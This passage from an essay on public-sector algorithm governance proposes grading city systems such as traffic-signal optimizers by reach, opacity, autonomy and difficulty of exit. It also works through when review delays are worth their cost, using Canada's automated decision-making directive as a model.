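One response is to make requirements stricter as a system gains power. Canada's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* does a version of this for federal decisions about particular people or businesses. It sorts systems into four levels, from those with brief, reversible effects to those with irreversible ones. Higher levels require more outside review, more human involvement and approval by more senior officials. The directive doesn't cover a city's traffic lights, but a city could grade its shared systems in a similar way.

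| What to grade | Light rules are enough if | Otherwise, add |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The system affects a few crossings | A council vote and published results for each affected group |
| Opacity | Anyone can work out the next action by hand | Independent tests, including rare cases such as a lone car on a side street |
| Autonomy | An engineer approves each change | Fixed limits, action logs and a tested fallback |
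| Difficulty of exit | People can leave with a phone call | A guaranteed minimum for everyone and an outside body that can order a pause |

Grading each feature separately avoids treating everything called AI alike. Google's Green Light is opaque but has little autonomy, so a city might require independent measurements without imposing new limits on the software. A fixed toll is easy to understand but hard for some commuters to avoid, so it needs an accountable vote even though it doesn't learn. Performative power could help with this grading because it rises with reach and falls when people have alternatives.

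The grade has to stay current as the system changes. If engineers compare each update only with the previous version, ten updates that each lengthen the longest wait by 3% will lengthen it by 34% in total, though no single update looks serious. They should compare each update with the version the council approved. A new model, a new source of personal data or a connection to another optimizer should also trigger a fresh review, even if the average results haven't changed.

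Critics can fairly reply that strict rules for new systems protect old ones that may be worse. Nobody had tested Pittsburgh's earlier signal timings for fairness to pedestrians, and Boston's old school hours gave more of the early starts to Black and Latino children. Meyer and colleagues make a similar point about experiments. An untested policy is often just one of the options a trial would have compared, and the people it harms can't blame an experiment because nobody ran one.

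How much review is worthwhile depends on how quickly a city could detect and undo a mistake. Suppose new signals would save 100 hours a day, so delaying them six months for review would lose about 18,000 hours of savings. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance the signals have a hidden fault that would waste 500 hours a day, and that the review would find it. If nobody would otherwise notice the fault for two years, the review prevents an expected loss of 36,500 hours and is worth the delay. If people would notice the fault within a month from published waiting times, and the city could then switch back, the expected loss is only 1,500 hours and the city should start sooner.

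So a city can move quickly with a signal plan that it measures closely, but it should review hard-to-reverse changes before they take effect. But that sum counts only total hours, and a fault that endangers a few people can justify a review even when the total doesn't. The city should also measure the systems it already has. If pedestrians wait 90 seconds under the old timings, residents need to know that before they decide whether a new optimizer is too risky.
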